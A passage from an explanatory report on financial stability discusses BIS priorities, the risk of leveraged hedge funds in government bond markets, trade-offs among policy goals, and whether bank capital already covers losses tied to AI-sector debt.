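BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) sets out broader priorities, including stable prices, sounder public finances, structural reforms and better protection against financial trouble outside banks. BIS (2026) is especially concerned about hedge funds that borrow heavily to trade government bonds, which it describes as a new link between public debt and financial stability. If these funds had to sell quickly, yields could jump for every borrower, including AI companies that had done nothing reckless.

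Some of these goals conflict in the short run. A central bank that raises rates to control inflation also makes AI debt more expensive, and could set off the downturn that regulators want to avoid. Cutting a government deficit would relieve pressure on yields but would also reduce spending in the economy. The BIS argues that discipline in one area gives policymakers more room to act in the others. A government with less debt could support the economy in a slump, for example, and a central bank that already had inflation under control could cut rates.

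Another objection is that banks could already absorb the losses and so don't need more protection. The Fed's June result and Singapore's bank test support this, and the ECB considers euro-area banks well placed to withstand shocks. The Bank of England moved in the opposite direction from the IMF's proposal in December 2025, when it lowered its estimate of the capital the banking system needs from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. It expects its completed review to support growth.

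The argument is weaker if yields rise during the slump, and it is little help to the insurers, pension funds and individual investors who would bear most of the losses. A bank can also pass its stress test by lending less, which protects its depositors but not the developers who need to refinance.
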